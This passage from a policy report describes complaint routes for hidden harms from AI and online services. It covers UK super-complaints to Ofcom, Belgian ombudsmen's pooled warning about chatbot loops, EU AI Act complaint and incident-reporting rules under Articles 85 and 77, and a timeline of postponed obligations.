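Britain lets expert organisations complain on behalf of people who may not know they have been harmed. Under the Online Safety Act, these organisations can bring a super-complaint to Ofcom about features or conduct that may cause significant harm to users, the public or a particular group. Individuals cannot use this route, and a super-complaint cannot be about a single post. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) transcribes the July 2025 House of Lords debate in which a minister explained the rules.

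To bring a super-complaint to Ofcom, an organisation must show that it represents users or the public, acts independently of the platforms and has expertise in online safety. Ofcom has 30 days to decide whether the organisation qualifies, then normally 90 more to assess the complaint and publish a response. It can pause the time limit while it waits for information. An organisation can usually bring only one super-complaint every six months, and Ofcom will reject one that merely repeats another from the previous two years.

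Ofcom has about four months to respond to a super-complaint, which is quick compared with most of the investigations in this report. But the deadline covers only the response, which may not announce any further action. Ofcom would still have to investigate the platform in the usual way, and its investigation of X has been slow. There is no public sign that Ofcom has answered a super-complaint yet, so it is not known whether the procedure reveals hidden harms or mostly tells Ofcom what it already knows.

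It also covers only services that the Act regulates. A charity could complain about manipulative AI accounts on a social network, but a complaint about a private conversation with a stand-alone chatbot would probably fail for the same reason that stopped Ofcom from investigating images made in Grok's own app.

Several peers asked in the debate why there was no ombudsman for individuals. Lord Stevenson recalled that the previous government had resisted the idea but agreed to a later review of how companies handle users' complaints. He hoped the review would recommend an ombudsman. An ombudsman would serve a different purpose from a super-complaint, which lets an organisation show that a pattern exists but can't get a particular user's account restored.

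### Belgium's pooled warning

Ombudsmen can also pool what they know. In October 2026, 28 Belgian ombudsman services jointly warned that automated systems were shutting people out, according to The Brussels Times' *'Trapped in AI loop'* (2026). They had received more than 117,000 questions and complaints in 2025, nearly 10,000 more than in 2024. The telecoms ombudsman, Luc Tuerlinckx, said that callers regularly got stuck in an "endless AI loop" and never reached a person. Many people gave up asserting their rights.

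The main strength of pooling is that it showed the problem ran through telecoms, banking, energy, shops and government at once, which no single service could have shown. However, the total covers every subject the services deal with, from train tickets to notaries, and the services did not say how many cases involved AI. It also leaves out the people most affected, those who gave up before they reached an ombudsman.

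Surveys can reach some of those people. The Dutch consumer association polled more than 10,000 people and found that seven in ten of those who had used a company's chatbot got no answer to their question. They then often found it hard or impossible to reach an employee, according to Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026). The association's panel members may be more critical than most customers, but the poll did not depend on complaints. The Dutch consumer regulator also reported in November that the service from such chatbots often falls short (Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026)).

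Belgium's ombudsmen mostly advised people to insist on an alternative when a digital service fails. Since the start of 2026, federal departments have been legally required to offer a telephone number, a postal address and a physical counter. The requirement has not applied to companies, although consumer matters made up 60% of the cases.

In a different kind of pooled complaint, three international organisations for older people, disabled people and human rights took Belgium to the European Committee of Social Rights on 28 September, arguing that people without digital access are losing services and rights (Steunpunt tot bestrijding van armoede's *Digitale ongelijkheden* (2026)). Their supporters collected more than 300 testimonies through 50 organisations, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaint filed against the Belgian government over digital exclusion* (2026). The committee's ruling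 will not bind Belgium, so it will work much like an ombudsman's recommendation to a whole country.

Meanwhile, other Belgians are using AI to complain more. Business AM's *AI-klachten overbelasten Belgische klanten- en ombudsdiensten* (2026) reports that very long, AI-written complaints full of irrelevant legal terms are overloading customer services and ombudsmen. The Flemish ombudsman is developing a tool to help people write shorter, more factual complaints. The AI-written complaints may take up time that ombudsmen could spend on people who couldn't get past a company's chatbot.

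### When companies must report incidents themselves

The AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by hiring software could qualify. In ordinary cases the supplier has up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

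The words "becomes aware" matter most for hidden harms. A company that never measures its errors, like Rite Aid, has nothing to report. The supplier in the invented example would not learn about its 2,000 extra rejections unless it tested for them. The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but the effect of this requirement will depend largely on whether authorities check the monitoring.

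There is no record to judge yet, because the duty covers high-risk systems and the rules for those have been postponed.

### Complaining under the AI Act

Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act complain to a market surveillance authority. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, complainants do not need a specific interest in the matter. A group such as Global Witness could therefore complain about a system that had never affected its staff. This makes Article 85 more useful for hidden harms than a right to complain that only victims could use.

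The EU AI Act gives complainants little control over what happens after they complain. Authorities must take complaints "into account" in their market surveillance (*Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*), but Article 85 contains no right to compensation. The Act's preamble relies instead on existing remedies in EU and national law (European Commission's *Recital 170*), and the Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights group, has called for clear national procedures setting out what people must provide, how they can obtain compensation and by when.

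People must also work out where to complain. The amended Act, published on EUR-Lex, gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems whose supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others. A complaint about hiring software might therefore go to the AI Office if the supplier developed the model itself, and to a national authority if it bought the model from another company. A complaint about the employer's own conduct would usually go to the national authority, and Ruth could hardly know which rule applied to her.

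The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* reduces this problem, because the AI Office can pass a misdirected complaint to the right authority if the complainant consents. Complainants must give their names and describe the suspected breach in detail, which is hard for someone who has only a rejection email. They receive a reference number, and the AI Office promises to tell them if the complaint falls outside its remit. A national authority that asks the AI Office to investigate is in a better position, because the office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

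Once it acts, the AI Office will have most of the powers that ombudsmen lack. It can inspect premises, order access to a system, impose fines and charge a company for each day it disobeys. It can also start a case without a complaint. If a company offers to change its practices, the AI Office can make the promise binding. Canada's federal privacy commissioner could not do that with OpenAI's promise.

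Article 77, as adopted in 2024, lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including some ombudsmen, demand the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems when they need them for their work (Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler 2024, *Article 77 Powers of Authorities Protecting Fundamental Rights*). If the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were breached, the body can ask a market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Each country decides which bodies qualify, and Ireland's list includes its Ombudsman. An office that can only make recommendations could then use evidence that otherwise only an enforcer could obtain. The ombudsman who had to judge a NatWest mortgage refusal without knowing the reason for it would have benefited from a similar power.

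However, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The right to complain under Article 85 |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on AI tools that undress people or make child sexual abuse material |
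| 2 December 2027 | The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and access to essential services |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

No Article 85 complaint is publicly known to have led to a decision. Until December 2027, an applicant can complain about hiring software, but the supplier will not have to meet most of the standards that an authority would use to judge the software. Rights bodies can ask for suppliers' documents, but suppliers do not yet have to write them. After that date, an equality body or an ombudsman could ask for the records behind the 100,000 applications, and then for a test, without waiting for either of the two complaints.
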